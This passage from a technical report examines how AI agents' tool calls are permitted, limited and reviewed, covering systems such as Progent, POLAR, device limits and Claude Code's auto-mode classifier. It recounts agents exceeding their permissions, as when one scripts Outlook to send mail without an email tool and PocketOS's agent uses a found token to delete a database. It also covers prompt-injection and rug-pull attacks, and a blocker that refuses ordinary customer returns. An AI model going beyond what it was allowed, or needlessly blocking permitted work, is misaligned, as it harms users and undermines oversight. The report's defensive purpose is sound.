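|---|---|---|
| A server | Any tool from `network-utilities` | Waking any machine, and every other tool on the server |
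| A server | Any tool from `home` | Every scene, and any tool for editing scenes |
| A server | Any tool from `webhooks` | Every webhook, and any tool for redirecting one |
| A tool | `wake_on_lan` | Waking any machine at any time |
| A tool | `activate_scene` | Scene 7, which includes the heater |
| A tool | `trigger_webhook` | `h-204`, which starts the deployment |
| Arguments | `wake_on_lan` for two named machines, on weekdays from 9:00 to 17:00 | The office workstation, if it is one of the two and has a job waiting |
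| Arguments | `activate_scene` for scene 7, from 18:00 to 22:00 | The heater at 19:00 in an empty room |
| Arguments | `trigger_webhook` for `h-101`, which posts a chat message | A deployment, if someone redirects `h-101` |

The rules for particular arguments prevent most of the accidents. The agent can no longer wake a server in the basement or start the deployment through `h-204`. But the user needs a file from the office workstation, so a useful rule has to permit the call that overwrites the shared files. Limiting the call to office hours helps only a little, because someone is more likely to notice the damage, but colleagues are also more likely to be working on the files.

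The time of day isn't in the call either, so the client has to check a clock as well as the arguments. Saltzer and Schroeder described a similar case, a file that users may open only on weekdays between 9:00 and 16:00. They observed that standard access controls can't express this rule, so the owner has to write a small program that every request must pass through.

Many clients offer only the coarser options. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) examined Cursor, Windsurf, Cline and Claude Desktop. By default, these programs ask the user to confirm every tool call. Users who tire of this can turn on automatic running. The basic form covers every tool on every connected server, and the detailed form covers only the tools and servers the user selects.

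### A new policy for each task

Fine-grained lists are laborious to write, and one list rarely suits every task. A list that lets an agent answer email in the morning and book flights in the afternoon is too permissive for either job. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write a separate list for each task. A rule in their system, Progent, names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and either allows or forbids matching calls. The rule for two machines would look roughly like this:

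```text
allow wake_on_lan
  when { mac in ["11:22:33:44:55:66", "11:22:33:44:55:77"] }
```

Progent checks the forbid rules first and then the allow rules, and it blocks any call that matches neither. The agent receives an error message with the reason, so it can try something else. Conditions can use comparisons, lists and text patterns, but only on the call's arguments, so another component would have to restrict calls to office hours.

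In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed:

1. The model writes a first policy from the user's request. It permits only a search for Alice's email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes adding the tools for this.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model narrows the permission to messages sent to that name.
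4. One of the recent messages contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The agent falls for it and tries to send the email, but no rule permits `send_email`, so Progent blocks the call.

The attacker might also trick the model that writes the policy into adding `send_email`. Progent therefore compares each new policy with the old one using an SMT solver, a program that can determine whether a logical formula holds in every case. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, and *P*′ is the proposed replacement, the solver checks whether

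*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

If a new policy adds no permissions, Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise, the change needs approval from a person or a preset rule. The set of permitted calls therefore cannot grow without approval, even if an attacker controls everything the agent reads.

Shi, He and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of simulated tasks with planted malicious instructions. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, which has ten scenarios, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents still completed about as many legitimate tasks as they did without Progent. These tests used a deliberately lax setting in which Progent approved every expansion automatically. When a person reviewed the policies for AgentDojo, no attack succeeded.

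The experiments also support writing rules for tool arguments. A rival defence limited which tools the agent could use for each task but did not check their arguments. It stopped fewer attacks than Progent and blocked more legitimate work.

Approvals may not burden users much, since only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo expanded the policy. That figure is a share of updates, so it doesn't show how often a user would see an approval prompt during a day's work.

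Progent's guarantee is only as good as its initial policies. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises it for depending on correct and complete policies, and warns that malicious text could lead an update to relax them. The solver addresses the second problem if someone reviews the policy expansions, but it can't detect whether the initial policy was too broad.

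We can learn little from the results about the three example calls, because the tests used attacks that pushed agents outside the user's task. Shi, He and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that need only the permissions the task requires. Waking the workstation needs only those permissions, so a well-written policy would permit the call with the correct address.

### Blocking what cannot be undone

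Another approach is to permit a call only if the agent could undo it. In *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a curator who knows the field describes in advance how to reverse the effects of each state-changing tool. Each description yields a score between 0 and 1 that takes the curator's confidence into account.

| What the curator records | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Another tool reverses the change exactly | *w* | Dimming a lamp |
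| The change is reversible under a condition | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 | Placing an order that the buyer can cancel until it ships |
| Another tool compensates, at a loss | *w* × (1 − loss) | Booking a room that the guest can cancel for a fee |
| The call uses something up for good | 0 | Erasing the only copy of a photo |
| The call has an external side effect | 0 | Emailing a client |

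Before a call runs, POLAR searches these descriptions for a sequence of steps that would undo it. The sequence gets the score of its weakest step. POLAR blocks the call if that score is below 0.80 or if no sequence exists. For example, suppose a booking can be undone by cancelling it for a fee. If the curator's confidence is 0.95 and the loss from the fee is 0.2, the score is 0.95 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.76, so POLAR blocks the booking. POLAR doesn't simulate the call or test whether the undoing steps would work.

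Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on τ²-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Each model did 150 runs per company with POLAR and 150 without. The average reward for completing tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. With the airline, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18, and the two stronger ones did worse.

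The retailer's results show how an allow-list can block useful work. Five of the six models did worse with POLAR, and gpt-oss-120B's reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR treated returning or exchanging a delivered item as an external side effect, so it blocked ordinary customer requests, including 150 returns and 103 exchanges attempted by gpt-oss-120B alone.

Even the gains with the airline may not come from reasoning about reversibility. In a separate test, Kang and colleagues let one model, Qwen3-8B, make only changes that another tool could reverse exactly. No airline tool qualified, so this version refused almost every change. The reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that POLAR is better than a simple blocker, and that the reward doesn't measure how much harm POLAR prevents.

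With plausible descriptions, POLAR would block `trigger_webhook` because of its external effects but permit `activate_scene` because another scene can switch the heater off. Whether POLAR permits `wake_on_lan` would depend on an irrelevant detail, namely whether the agent has a tool for shutting the workstation down. If it has none, POLAR would block the call, along with every harmless wake-up, because nothing could undo it. If it has one, the curator would probably record that tool as the exact reverse of `wake_on_lan`, and POLAR would permit the call even though a shutdown doesn't restore the overwritten files.

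### Required labels and required steps

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from aviation safety to work backwards from the losses people want to avoid to the rules. In its example, an agent resolves calendar clashes. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting with a colleague. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to the colleague. There is no attacker, and each call is a normal part of the agent's job.

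From this loss they derive two precise rules. An email must not contain event details that are private to someone other than the recipient, and after every change to an event, the agent must email each attendee once. To enforce rules like these, they propose four lists:

- a blocklist of sequences that the system always refuses;
- an allowlist of sequences that run without confirmation;
- a confirmation list of sequences that the user has to approve;
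- a "mustlist" of steps that the agent has to take.

Unlike ordinary permissions, the mustlist can require an agent to do something. In the heater example, it could require the agent to read the room's motion sensor before activating scene 7. A further rule would have to refuse the call if the room was empty. Together, the two rules could distinguish evenings when the heater is wanted from evenings when it isn't.

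These rules need reliable information about tools and data, so Doshi and colleagues would require every MCP server to declare what its tools can do, whether their data is confidential, and whether their output is trustworthy. A client could then stop private data from reaching any tool labelled `external_write`, including tools it has not encountered. A label can also be "unsure", in which case the client could ask the user.

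Doshi and colleagues checked the idea in Alloy, a language for describing systems in formal logic, whose software searches every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. It quickly found ways for private data to leak when the rules were absent, but none when they were applied. Under the rules, the agent could still reschedule an event and notify the participants. This is good evidence that the rules are consistent and achieve their aim in the model, but it isn't evidence about real agents, since the test involved no language model or MCP server and they had yet to build the program that would intercept calls. The guarantee also depends on truthful labels. For tools from an open market, they suggest certification or a list of trusted vendors, which again means giving permission to a whole server.

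### Rules for a whole session

The risk of permitting a tool depends on which other tools the agent has. Suppose a user permits `activate_scene` only for scene 2, which controls two lamps. If the agent also has a tool for editing scenes, it can add the heater to scene 2 and then activate it, and both calls comply with the list. Saltzer and Schroeder noticed the same difficulty with files. Checking a file's list of permitted readers isn't enough to tell whether someone can read it, because that person may be able to change the list.

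Most published rules for sessions are meant to prevent data theft through combinations of tools like Willison's "lethal trifecta". *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) proposes that the most sensitive data should determine the rules for the whole session. If *C*₀ is the classification of the data at the start and *C*₁ to *C*ₙ are those of the tools, the session's level is

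*C* = max(*C*₀, *C*₁, …, *C*ₙ).

Once the level reaches "confidential", the system rejects any combination that includes an external-facing tool. A tool can also prohibit external transmission, and no later tool can lift that prohibition.

Other systems adjust the set of tools before the agent starts. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes an example company that doesn't let an agent have permission to read its database together with permission for external email or web requests. If a task seems to need both, the system removes the external one. That prevents a leak, but it also stops an employee who has a good reason to email a customer figures from the database.

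*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) bases the choice of visible tools on the user's request. A request for a summary makes only reading and formatting tools visible, while a request to delete something makes the deletion tool visible but requires a check first. The policy for a session can remove tools from the set the administrator has permitted but cannot add any. It can also limit resources, dates and the amount of data exported.

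Hiding a tool from a model does not block calls to it unless the client also checks each call. When Li and Gao removed a tool that a model had already seen, the model could still name it from the earlier conversation, and the client still ran the call. A secure client has to check the list before every call, which is another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, "complete mediation".

Rules about data can't catch every harmful action. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) proposes a way to control what data each tool call carries, but notes that a harmful command, such as one to delete something, may carry no data worth protecting. The same is true of a wake-up packet or a scene number. For the example calls, a more useful session rule would prevent an agent from using both the tool that activates scenes and the tool that edits them in the same session.

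### Narrow credentials and read-only modes

Withholding a tool from an agent doesn't always prevent the action. *Your Agent Has a Side Door*, by Ben Greenberg, retells a story from Michael Forrester of the consulting firm Accenture. An employee wanted an agent to send an email, but the company hadn't given it an email tool. The agent wrote a script that sent the message through Outlook on the employee's computer, using the employee's access. An allow-list of MCP tools didn't prevent this because the agent didn't use an MCP tool.

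Greenberg proposes letting the mail service decide, based on the identity behind each request. An agent with its own narrow credential would then face the same limit whether it used a tool, a script or a browser, as long as it couldn't also use the user's credential. In the PocketOS case, a token limited to web domains would have made the deletion fail. Broad credentials seem to be common. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) observes that MCP tools often have more authority than they need.

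A narrow credential limits what a tool can do even if the tool's description is false, but it can only be as specific as the service's permissions allow. For example, a home-automation system may offer a permission to activate scenes but no way to exclude the scene that controls the heater.

Read-only modes are much easier to set up. The user turns on one setting, and the server offers only tools that read. Model Context Protocol reports an uptake of about 17% for GitHub's read-only mode, which suggests that a substantial minority find it practical. The figure doesn't show how many of the others need to make changes and how many have never looked at the setting.

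A read-only mode, like excluding the tools by name, would block all three example calls along with every harmless use of the same tools. It therefore suits an agent that only reviews code or answers questions about a project. The mode relies on the server's developer to classify the tools correctly. A read-only credential is safer, because the service refuses a change even if the developer has misclassified a tool.

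An allow-list can take little work to set up, even for people who need more than read access. Someone who uses ten of the roughly 3,300 tools on the Cloudflare server has to list ten names. Tools that Cloudflare adds later stay off the list, so the user doesn't have to review them. Lists could be shorter still with the declarations that Kovalenko and Redchych use in their simulated world, where each tool has a declaration of the resources it reads and writes, such as `event:{event_id}` for a tool that updates a calendar event. A client could use such declarations to permit every tool that writes only to calendar events. But a declaration written in good faith for `wake_on_lan` would probably name the machine and leave out the shared drive.

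### When an approved tool changes

A user's approval of a tool can stay in force after the tool changes. *ETDI* (2025) describes a hypothetical tool called "Daily Wallpaper" that changes the user's desktop picture. After the user approves it, its provider adds code that searches the user's documents for financial keywords and uploads what it finds. The name and version number stay the same, so the client doesn't ask for approval again. Security researchers call this a rug pull. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, current clients don't alert users when a tool's definition changes.

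A client can detect such changes by pinning the definition. When the user approves a tool, the client saves a hash, a short fingerprint of the definition's full text. It recomputes the hash each time the server lists its tools and, if the two differ, blocks the tool until the user has seen what changed. ETDI also proposes that providers sign their definitions so that a client can verify who published a version. A signature doesn't show that a description is true, since a dishonest provider can sign a false one.

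Pinning has a cost, because correcting a spelling mistake changes the hash as much as adding a dangerous parameter does. It also covers only what the server publishes:

| What changes after approval | Would a pinned definition reveal it? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| The description, schema or annotations | Yes | Signed definitions |
| The handler of a local server | No | Pinning the exact version of the server's code and of the libraries it uses |
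| The handler of a remote server | No | A narrow credential, which limits what the new code can do |
| The devices in scene 7, or the target of `h-101` | No | An argument with the version that the user approved |
| The queue on the workstation | No | A check at the time of the call |

The "Daily Wallpaper" provider could therefore avoid detection by changing only the code. *MCP-38* lists this as a separate variant, where the developer adds a back door without changing the interface. It also warns that the libraries a server depends on may become malicious without the server's developer knowing.

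Developers could extend pinning to opaque arguments. If `activate_scene` took a version number as well as a scene number, the user could approve version 3 of scene 7. Adding the heater would create version 4, and the server would refuse the old approval. This would catch a heater added after the approval, but not an already approved heater that now comes on in an empty room. The workstation's queue is harder to pin because it changes whenever someone adds a job or a job finishes, so an approval tied to its contents would be out of date almost immediately.

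## Limits enforced by the server or the device

A permission controls whether a call may start, and a limit restricts what the call can do after the server accepts it. If a user permits `activate_scene` and the call turns on a heater, the heater may stay on all night unless it has a limit, such as a timer that switches it off after half an hour however it was turned on.

Laboratories that let agents run instruments use both permissions and operating limits. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) describes an MCP server with three privilege levels, called safe, unsafe and dangerous, which determine the classes of tool available to the agent. These levels are permissions, so a level that includes a tool for setting a voltage doesn't by itself cap the voltage. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins*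 (2026) describes a safety agent with preset operating limits, including a maximum voltage and power.

A server may refuse a call that requests a temperature above the heater's maximum. This check resembles a client's rule about arguments, except that the server can use the device's own data. A thermostat that cuts the power at the maximum gives more protection, because it also works if the agent bypasses MCP and sends the command from a script.

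### What a device can check

The server can look up what scene 7 contains, and the heater can measure its own temperature. A device also receives commands from every source. Two agents can each stay within their own allowance while their combined total is still too high, and only the device or a server they share can add up that total.

The right limit can also differ between two machines of the same model. Calibration drifts and parts wear, so the same instruction may require different safe movements on each machine (Zhu and Cai, 2026, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*). A client that works with many kinds of device would struggle to keep track of these differences.

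*PACE-SIMS* (2026) describes an automated system for secondary ion mass spectrometry, which analyses a specimen by eroding it with a beam of ions. A state machine, rather than the AI agent, enforces the system's safety limits on motion, the number of scans and the permitted operations. A state machine is a conventional program that allows only certain steps from each state.

A device can still apply the right limit to wrong information. Zhu and Cai note that a sensor may report a plausible number after a calibration fault. Even a heater that measures its temperature perfectly has no information about whether anyone wants the room warm.

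### The Model Hardware Standard

On 27 August 2026, Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS) to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers. MHS is a specification for how agents operate physical devices, and it works with any device that has a programmable interface and with models from any company. It began as a collaboration with the Janelia Research Campus, a biology institute.

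Connecting a device takes four steps:

1. The user installs a driver, software that translates between a computer and the device. The driver offers simple commands to read a value, such as the current temperature, or to write one, such as a new target temperature.
2. The user adds facts that the device's code may not contain, such as the weight of a robot arm. The user can write these in ordinary language or answer an agent's questions about the equipment.
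3. The driver produces a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust, and which safety limits the system will enforce.
4. The agent uses this file to operate the device through MCP, the command line or code.

TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives the example of a vendor who limits the speeds and angles at which an AI may move a heavy robot arm.

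Limits in the driver are especially useful when an agent writes code. In one test, Anthropic's model Claude adjusted a laser, checked the beam through a camera and repeated this until it had learned how to align the laser. It then wrote a script that runs the whole alignment with a single command. A client that asks for approval before each call would ask at most once about that script, but a limit in the driver could apply to every adjustment the script makes.

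Someone still has to supply the right limits, and Zhu and Cai caution that a common driver can't infer them accurately or guarantee that the user's descriptions are complete. If the user doesn't mention that a heater stands next to a curtain, the reference file won't include it either.

#### What the partner trials showed

Most published results are about speed and convenience. The table combines Anthropic's account with figures from Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections*.

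| Partner | Task | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | Testing how the effect of a substance varies with its dose, using a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robot arm and cameras | Setup took eight hours instead of weeks, and experiments ran three times faster. MHS blocked six deliberately induced faults before any hardware moved |
| QuEra Computing | Returning a quantum computer's laser to its exact frequency | Recovery took 6 seconds instead of 150, and succeeded in 99.3% of 700 blind trials, compared with 58% for the earlier script |
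| Genentech | Measuring the protein in a sample | Claude adjusted the transfer rate for liquids of different thickness, but mistook foaming for a software fault |

Carnegie Mellon's six faults are the only direct test of safety in the table. Digital Trends doesn't say what the faults were or how the researchers chose them. Six is also so few that a system that missed one fault in three would still block six randomly chosen faults about 9% of the time, since (2/3)⁶ ≈ 0.09. QuEra's 700 trials are much more convincing, but they measure how reliably a controller restores the laser, not whether MHS prevents damage.

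In Genentech's trial, when samples foamed, Claude repeatedly sent the same command to clear the bubbles. The researchers had to explain that the problem was physical and needed a physical fix. Safety limits may not catch this kind of problem, because each command was presumably within the liquid handler's limits on speed and volume. A limit on repeated attempts would have stopped Claude sooner and brought in a person.

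#### What nobody has tested independently

All of these results come from Anthropic and its partners. Zhu and Cai observe that no independent programme had tested whether devices conform to the standard. The claim that MHS makes devices safe for agents to operate therefore rests on the preview. Anthropic plans to build more safety evaluations with its partners and to release the findings when it makes MHS open source.

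eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026) notes that the announcement doesn't detail how MHS authenticates agents, restricts their roles, isolates the network, protects drivers from tampering or logs commands. Someone who could alter a driver might be able to remove its limits.

Zhu and Cai would also require protection that doesn't depend on the model or the driver, including a separate emergency stop and interlocks, which prevent an operation while conditions are unsafe. A door switch that keeps a machine from starting with its door open is one example of an interlock. They recommend testing first in simulation, then on real hardware with harmless materials, then under expert supervision, and then with deliberate faults. They would let an agent work unattended for longer only after these tests.

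Anthropic had not released MHS publicly by late September, when Mint's *Anthropic’s new AI system lets lab machines talk to each other* still described free availability as a plan. European law may soon affect how companies use MHS. TNW reports that the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers AI-based safety functions and no longer lets manufacturers self-certify products in high-risk categories. TNW argues that a file limiting a robot arm's speed performs a safety function, so whoever writes it may have written a regulated component. TNW's report does not cite any regulator confirming this reading.

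### Quotas and physical retries

In the week after Anthropic's announcement, Fastly, a company that runs customers' software on servers around the world, published a prototype of a server for MHS devices. It extends Fastly's existing MCP server, which already checks the caller's identity, the caller's permissions and the format of the arguments before a handler runs. The prototype adds three things:

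- It compares every call with the device's declared limits, such as a temperature range, before forwarding it.
- It applies a quota to each device, because repeated commands can wear out hardware even if each one is legitimate.
- It records every decision with a hashed form of the caller's identity and a number that links related entries. It doesn't store access tokens or arguments in readable form.

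A quota becomes more useful in combination with a limit on each call. Suppose a heater draws power *P*, a timer switches it off after a time *d*, and a quota allows *n* activations per evening. The heater then uses at most

*E* = *n* × *P* × *d*.

If a timer turns off a two-kilowatt heater after half an hour and a quota allows only two activations, the heater uses at most two kilowatt-hours, even if an agent gets stuck in a loop. Both limits are necessary because one activation could last all night without the timer, and an agent could restart the timer indefinitely without the quota.

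Fastly's design checks commands in the network, so a command that reaches the device by another route skips the checks, and the device still needs its own limits. The records can help people investigate an accident but can't prevent one. If the arguments aren't readable, an investigator might not be able to tell which temperature the agent had requested. Fastly also published its prototype before MHS had a public schema and reported no tests of the checks.

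Fastly argues that a fast, reliable connection is a safety measure, because a delay leaves the agent unsure whether its command arrived. The company sells fast connections, but its point about repeated commands is sound. If a customer submits an order form twice, the shop may send two parcels, but it can find the duplicate in its records and correct it. Repeating a physical movement can be worse.

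Suppose an agent tells a robot arm to move 10 centimetres forward, but the connection fails and the arm stops after 6. If the agent repeats the command, the arm ends up 16 centimetres from its starting point and may hit something. A command to move to an absolute position is safer because repeating it leads to the same place, but the arm may have dropped a plate in its path during the first attempt.

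An idempotency key would stop the arm from carrying out the same command twice, but it wouldn't finish the interrupted movement or show where the arm is. The controller has to read the arm's position, and perhaps a camera image, before anyone can choose the next step.

The first attempt may also have used up the material, as *PACE-SIMS* points out about measurements that consume the specimen. If the operator discovers a failure only when analysing the results, repeating the measurement can't fix it. For such equipment, the check has to happen before or during the run.

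### Previews and consent

The server can also show what a call would do and wait for consent. This can help with costs and opaque arguments, since the server can look both up.

Lightning Labs' *mcp*, part of the documentation for the company's Wavelength wallet, describes such a procedure for a tool called `ark.vtxos.refresh`. The tool renews some of the funds in a bitcoin wallet and charges a fee. At the command line, the software can ask the user to accept the fee. An MCP call has no interactive prompt, so the server uses two arguments instead:

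1. If the agent calls the tool without consent, the server returns an error that tells it to request a preview.
2. The agent calls the tool again with `dry_run: true`, and the server returns an itemised estimate of the fee without renewing anything.
3. The agent makes a third call with `yes: true`, which acknowledges the fee, and the server queues the renewal.

In this procedure, the agent can supply the consent itself, because `yes: true` is an ordinary argument that the model can set without asking anyone. The documentation doesn't describe a check that the agent requested a preview first, which suggests that an agent could send `yes: true` straight away. The estimate is only advisory, and the flag doesn't set a maximum fee.

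The procedure is still worthwhile because it prevents an agent from paying a fee just because it left out an argument. It also puts the amount into the agent's context, where the model can compare it with the user's instructions. Since the preview is a separate call, a client could run every preview automatically and ask the user before any call with `yes: true`.

A server could make the preview compulsory by returning a one-time code that is valid only for the same arguments and up to a maximum fee. The agent would have to include the code in the real call, so it could not skip the preview or change the order afterwards. However, it could still copy the code without showing the user anything.

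The server has to ask for a person's consent through a channel that the agent can't use. MCP's request for more input goes through the client, so it works if the client shows the question to the user and doesn't let the model answer. A server that doesn't trust the client could send a code to the user's phone or require someone to press a button on the device. Each of these fails if the agent can read the user's messages or operate the phone.

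Lightning Labs is stricter about the wallet's secrets. Its server offers no MCP tools for creating or unlocking a wallet, because passwords and recovery phrases could leak into the agent's logs or reach the company that runs the model. An agent with command-line access could start the unlocking command there, but it would still need the password.

### Smart-home rules

A smart lock can enforce a similar limit by requiring a code to unlock the front door but not to lock it. If the household hasn't given the agent the code, a confused agent could lock someone out but couldn't let a stranger in. The protection disappears if the user types the code into the conversation or saves it in a file that the agent can read, as with the token that PocketOS's agent found.

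Manufacturers have begun to include agents in their device standards. According to IT之家's *小米联合北京大学发布《物联网设备模型技术白皮书》* (2026), a Chinese news report, the electronics company Xiaomi and Peking University have written a white paper on a common format for describing smart devices. The format supports MCP, and the design combines device authentication and access control with a confirmation step that depends on how risky the AI's operation is. Xiaomi draws on its experience with more than 1.16 billion connected devices, but the report gives no figures on how well the confirmation step works and doesn't list which operations count as risky.

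A home-automation system can also restrict which devices an agent may control. An agent that is barred from controlling the heater can still turn it on by activating scene 7 if the system checks only whether the agent may activate the scene. If the system checks each device in the scene instead, the lamps dim and the heater stays off. Checking each device also protects the user when someone adds a heater to a scene that the agent already uses.

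### Limits for the three example calls

The most effective limits for the three calls are on the heater, the deployment system and the workstation, because the effects happen there.

| Call | A suitable limit | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| `activate_scene(7)` | The heater switches off after half an hour, or sooner if it overheats, and accepts two remote activations per evening | Up to two kilowatt-hours of electricity, and a fire if something flammable is touching the heater |
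| `trigger_webhook("h-204")` | The deployment system gives the new version to 1% of customers first and restores the old one if errors increase | Those customers may lose work or purchases, and some faults don't show up as errors |
| `wake_on_lan(mac)` | The workstation doesn't resume queued jobs after a remote wake-up until someone at the desk confirms | The job may be late, and it can still overwrite files if that person confirms without checking |

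The heater's timer also switches off the heat for a person sitting in the room. A motion sensor could extend the time while someone is there, but it may not detect a person who is reading or asleep.

The limit on deployments greatly reduces the number of people affected. If the company has 50,000 customers, about 500 receive the new version at first. But the automatic return to the old version depends on what the company measures. A fault that crashes the shop's website would probably trigger it, while one that shows the wrong price might not, because every page would still load. If the new version has already changed the format of the customer database, restoring the old software may not be enough.

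The `wake_on_lan` server can't provide a useful limit, since a single packet is enough to start the job, but the workstation's job scheduler can control the overwriting directly. The scheduler could record a hash of each target file when someone queues the job. When the job resumes, it would overwrite a file only if the hash still matched. This avoids waiting for a person, which would defeat the purpose of jobs meant to run at night.

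This would protect any changes colleagues had saved in the meantime and still let the agent wake the machine and fetch its file. It wouldn't protect a file that nobody had edited but somebody still needed in its old form. The shared drive could keep earlier versions of such files, which would reduce the loss to the time colleagues spent working from the wrong version before they noticed.

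## Review of each call by a model or a person

Many devices and services have no suitable limits of their own, but the client can still check each call before sending it, using information beyond the call's text and the tool's label. In semantic review, a model or a person judges, before a call runs, what it would do in the circumstances.

Checking a call against a deny-list or a tool's label gives the same verdict every time the same call is made. A reviewer can allow `git push --force` when the user has just asked for it and block it an hour later, when the user has asked only for a tidier project. A reviewer can also allow `activate_scene(7)` for a user who complains of the cold and block it for one who is leaving for the airport. But this works only if the reviewer receives the information that distinguishes the cases in each pair.

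### How Claude Code's auto mode works

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second language model, the classifier, approves or blocks calls in the user's place. Anthropic introduced the mode in March 2026 and began making it the default in August. According to Anthropic's documentation, each call goes through these steps until one of them settles it:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own allow, ask and deny rules. It suspends allow rules that are broad enough to permit any code, such as a rule for every Python command, because the riskiest commands would otherwise skip review.
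2. It runs read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder without review, with a few exceptions such as protected files.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to third-party tools.
4. If the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can look for another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

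The `wake_on_lan` tool has no annotations, so a call to it reaches Claude Code's classifier unless the user has a rule for it. Codex, by contrast, may run the call without sending it to its automatic reviewer. A developer can also mark an MCP tool as requiring the user's own answer, and Claude Code then asks the user even if an allow rule matches. In Code Mode, the agent writes code that calls tools, and the classifier reviews that code once but not the individual calls inside it.

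Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that works in two stages. In the first, the classifier gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt. This stage keeps the cost down, and most calls pass it. If the verdict is to block, the classifier reviews the same material again with instructions to reason carefully, and its second verdict counts. This second review removes most of the false alarms.

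#### What the classifier receives

Claude Code gives the classifier the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls, except read-only lookups. It withholds the agent's text so that a mistaken claim, such as that the user has already agreed, can't lead the classifier to approve a call. It also withholds the results of tool calls because they may contain an attacker's instructions.

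In Anthropic's tests, the classifier missed more harmful actions when it also received the agent's text and the tool results. It missed the fewest when it received only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

Anthropic accepts that withholding tool results leaves the classifier with less information about a call than the agent that proposed it. If the agent tries to cancel `job abc123`, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a list or made it up. Similarly, if the agent looked up scene 7 and found a heater in it, the classifier normally wouldn't receive that result.

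#### The classifier's rules

Users can edit the classifier's rules, which are written in ordinary language. Anthropic arranges them in four levels. Hard denials always apply, while soft denials apply unless an exception or the user's explicit request overrides them. The request has to describe the exact action, so "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a forced push, but "force-push this branch" does.

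The default rules block production deployments, mass deletions in cloud storage and searches for usable access tokens. PocketOS's agent did something close to the last of these before it deleted the database.

### Mistral's smart-approve

The AI company Mistral offers a similar option, smart-approve, in its coding agent Vibe Code. According to Mistral's *Safety, approvals, and permissions*, Vibe first applies the user's permission rules, then reuses any approval the user gave for the same call earlier in the session. If neither decides whether the call can run, a model judges it from the user's request and the tool's arguments. Calls it judges safe run immediately, with a note explaining why.

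When its classifier flags a call as risky, Vibe holds the call back and sends the agent the reason. Vibe asks the user to confirm if the agent keeps making risky calls, retries the same one, or proposes a call the classifier can't decide on. A flagged call never runs without confirmation.

Reusing approvals saves prompts, but like static rules, it doesn't account for changes in the situation. Suppose the user approves `activate_scene(7)` at six o'clock while sitting in the room. If the session is still open at eleven and the room is empty, Vibe would presumably run the same call again without a new judgement.

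By default, the classifier is a small, fast Mistral model if one is available. Mistral notes that a larger model may classify risk more accurately but adds delay and cost. The documentation includes no error rates. Mistral warns that smart-approve is "a classifier, not a sandbox", because an approved call runs with all of the user's access.

### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of calls. The second consists of real "overeager" actions, in which an agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

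| Test set | Calls | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calls by Anthropic's employees | 10,000 | Blocks a harmless call | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Allows a harmful call | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Allows a harmful call | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more harmful calls through. The 17% miss rate, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

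To get a sense of scale, suppose that 20 of 10,000 calls are harmful:

- missed calls: 0.17 × 20 ≈ 3
- false alarms: 0.004 × 9,980 ≈ 40

The classifier would block about 57 calls, about 70% of them by mistake. That is tolerable because a mistaken block usually leads to just one retry. The three calls it wrongly allows could do much more harm, and given the confidence interval, there could be two to six of them.

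Anthropic collected each of the 52 actions from a session in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set can't include harm that nobody noticed. A queued job that overwrote shared files would be included only if somebody had traced the damage back to the agent.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission for a forced push. By contrast, the user's request plausibly covers each of the three example calls, but the danger doesn't appear in anything the classifier receives.

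#### Newer figures

The classifier in those tests ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the default is now Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives newer results but doesn't repeat the test on overeager actions.

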